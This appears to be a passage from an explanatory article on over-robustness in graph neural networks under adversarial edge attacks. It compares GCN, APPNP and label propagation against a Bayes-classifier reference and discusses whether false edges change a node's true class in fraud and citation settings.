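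Over-robustness is the difference between two averages, divided by the first. The first is the number of edge changes a model withstands at each node, divided by the node's degree and averaged over the nodes. The second is calculated the same way, except that the count at each node stops where the Bayes classifier's answer changes. For example, if a model withstands four changes at every node but the Bayes classifier's answer changes at the fourth, the model's over-robustness is 25%.

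The table shows over-robustness in per cent at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to each node's degree. The first attack connects the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. GR-BCD is an adaptive attack.

| Model | Similar features | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.3 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| APPNP | 30.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3 | 17.7 | not tested |
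| Network without edges | 35.6 | 26.4 | not applicable |
| Label propagation | 13.7 | 5.4 | not tested |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Against the first attack, the GNNs were almost as over-robust as a network without edges. The new neighbours belong to the other class but have features like the target's, so a GNN that uses only features tends to keep its original prediction. The stronger attacks usually cause the GCN to misclassify the node before its true class changes, which reduces over-robustness. The same GCN can therefore be too sensitive to some edges and not sensitive enough to others.

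Correcting the robustness measure can also change how models rank. The ranking changed little under strong attacks, but under DICE, label propagation looked like the least robust method until the correction, which made it the most robust for K up to 0.5. In a separate experiment on random graphs with a few very well-connected nodes, Nettack's degree test barely changed over-robustness.

### What reduces over-robustness

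Label propagation spreads known labels along edges. It repeatedly averages the labels over each node's neighbours while partly preserving the starting values. Gosch and colleagues also applied it after a GNN, using the GNN's predictions as the starting values for unlabelled nodes. The combined model uses the neighbours' actual labels, as the Bayes classifier does.

At K = 0.5, this raised the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%, close to the Bayes classifier's 90.3%. These experiments had plenty of labels, which suits the method. On Cora with 20 training labels per class, label propagation alone reached 13% accuracy. Adding it to a GCN barely changed accuracy (83.0%, compared with 82.3% without it) and made the predictions less robust to the similar-feature edges.

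That last result is harder to interpret because nobody knows the Bayes classifier for Cora. Gosch and colleagues take the lower robustness as evidence of less over-robustness, but it could also mean that the model is easier to mislead. On Cora-ML, a GCN's predictions for nodes with one neighbour withstood a median of more than ten added edges to nodes with similar features. These predictions look over-robust if the new citations are genuine evidence about a paper's topic, but they should stay the same if the citations are false.

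### When the class is a fact about the node

In many applications, false edges cannot change a node's true class. For example, a fraudulent account that links itself to honest accounts is still fraudulent. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks* that fraudsters can mislead GNN-based detectors through attacks such as data poisoning. Such a mistake would still matter to a bank even if the best possible classifier would have made it too.

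The block model supports this reply. It assigns a node's class before drawing any edges, so an attacker who adds edges later doesn't change that class. The added edges change which class is most probable according to a classifier that treats every edge as genuine.

A classifier that accounted for a possible attacker could assign a different class. Suppose the graph in the worked example has 500 nodes per class, with p = 0.6% and q = 0.15%, and an attacker gives some nodes two false edges to random nodes of the other class. A node with one A-neighbour and two B-neighbours could then be a class-A node under attack. If the attacker has targeted more than about 12% of the nodes, A is again the more probable class. The Bayes classifier is therefore a good reference when changes to a graph are genuine, but not necessarily when an attacker made them.

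Whether new edges change a node's true class depends on what the class means and where the edges come from. In community detection, a node's community depends on its connections, so changing enough edges can move it to another community. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) applies Nettack and Metattack to this task, where a changed prediction may be correct.

New citations can be interpreted as changing a paper's true class or only a model's prediction. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes a quantum computing paper labeled "Physics". After several computer science papers cite it, a GCN changes the label to "Computer Science", and the study treats this as a change in the true label. If an attacker had invented the citations, the same change would count as a successful attack in a robustness study. The paper's text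 is the same in both cases, so if the text defines the topic, the topic has not changed.

In social networks, too, new edges can reflect a change in an account's true class or disguise a class that hasn't changed. If an attacker takes over an honest account and uses it maliciously, its true class has changed, and the new edges are evidence of that. Gosch and colleagues suggest label propagation as a defence in this case, since an over-robust model could continue to treat the account as honest. But if a fraudulent account adds honest contacts as a disguise, the model should still classify it as fraudulent.

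### Low-degree nodes and models without edges

If edges help define the class, the attack budget should depend on the node's degree. In the block model, the number of edge changes needed to alter the best answer rises roughly in proportion to degree and, on average, rarely exceeds it when edges matter (K up to 3). Adding five false edges to a node with one neighbour is therefore a poor test of whether the model is at fault. A limit of half the degree, like the one in Gosch and colleagues' adversarial training experiments, avoids most such cases, but if rounded down it allows no changes to nodes with one neighbour.

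If a node's class doesn't depend on its edges, low-degree nodes really are the most exposed. A new account has few genuine links, so an attacker can outnumber them with only a few false ones. Reducing the attack budget would only hide that risk. The defender needs informative features or a way to make false edges harder to add.

The two readings also differ on networks that ignore edges. If edges help define a node's class, such a network is a poor example of robustness, because its prediction stays the same even when the true class changes. Its lead over GNNs under large attack budgets in the 2022 benchmark would then be partly due to over-robustness.

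If false edges leave a node's true class unchanged, the network without edges really is more accurate than the GCN on attacked nodes, but it is less accurate on nodes that nobody attacks. Based on that benchmark's results for Nettack on Cora, it would be a better choice than the GCN only if attackers reached more than roughly 29% of the nodes.
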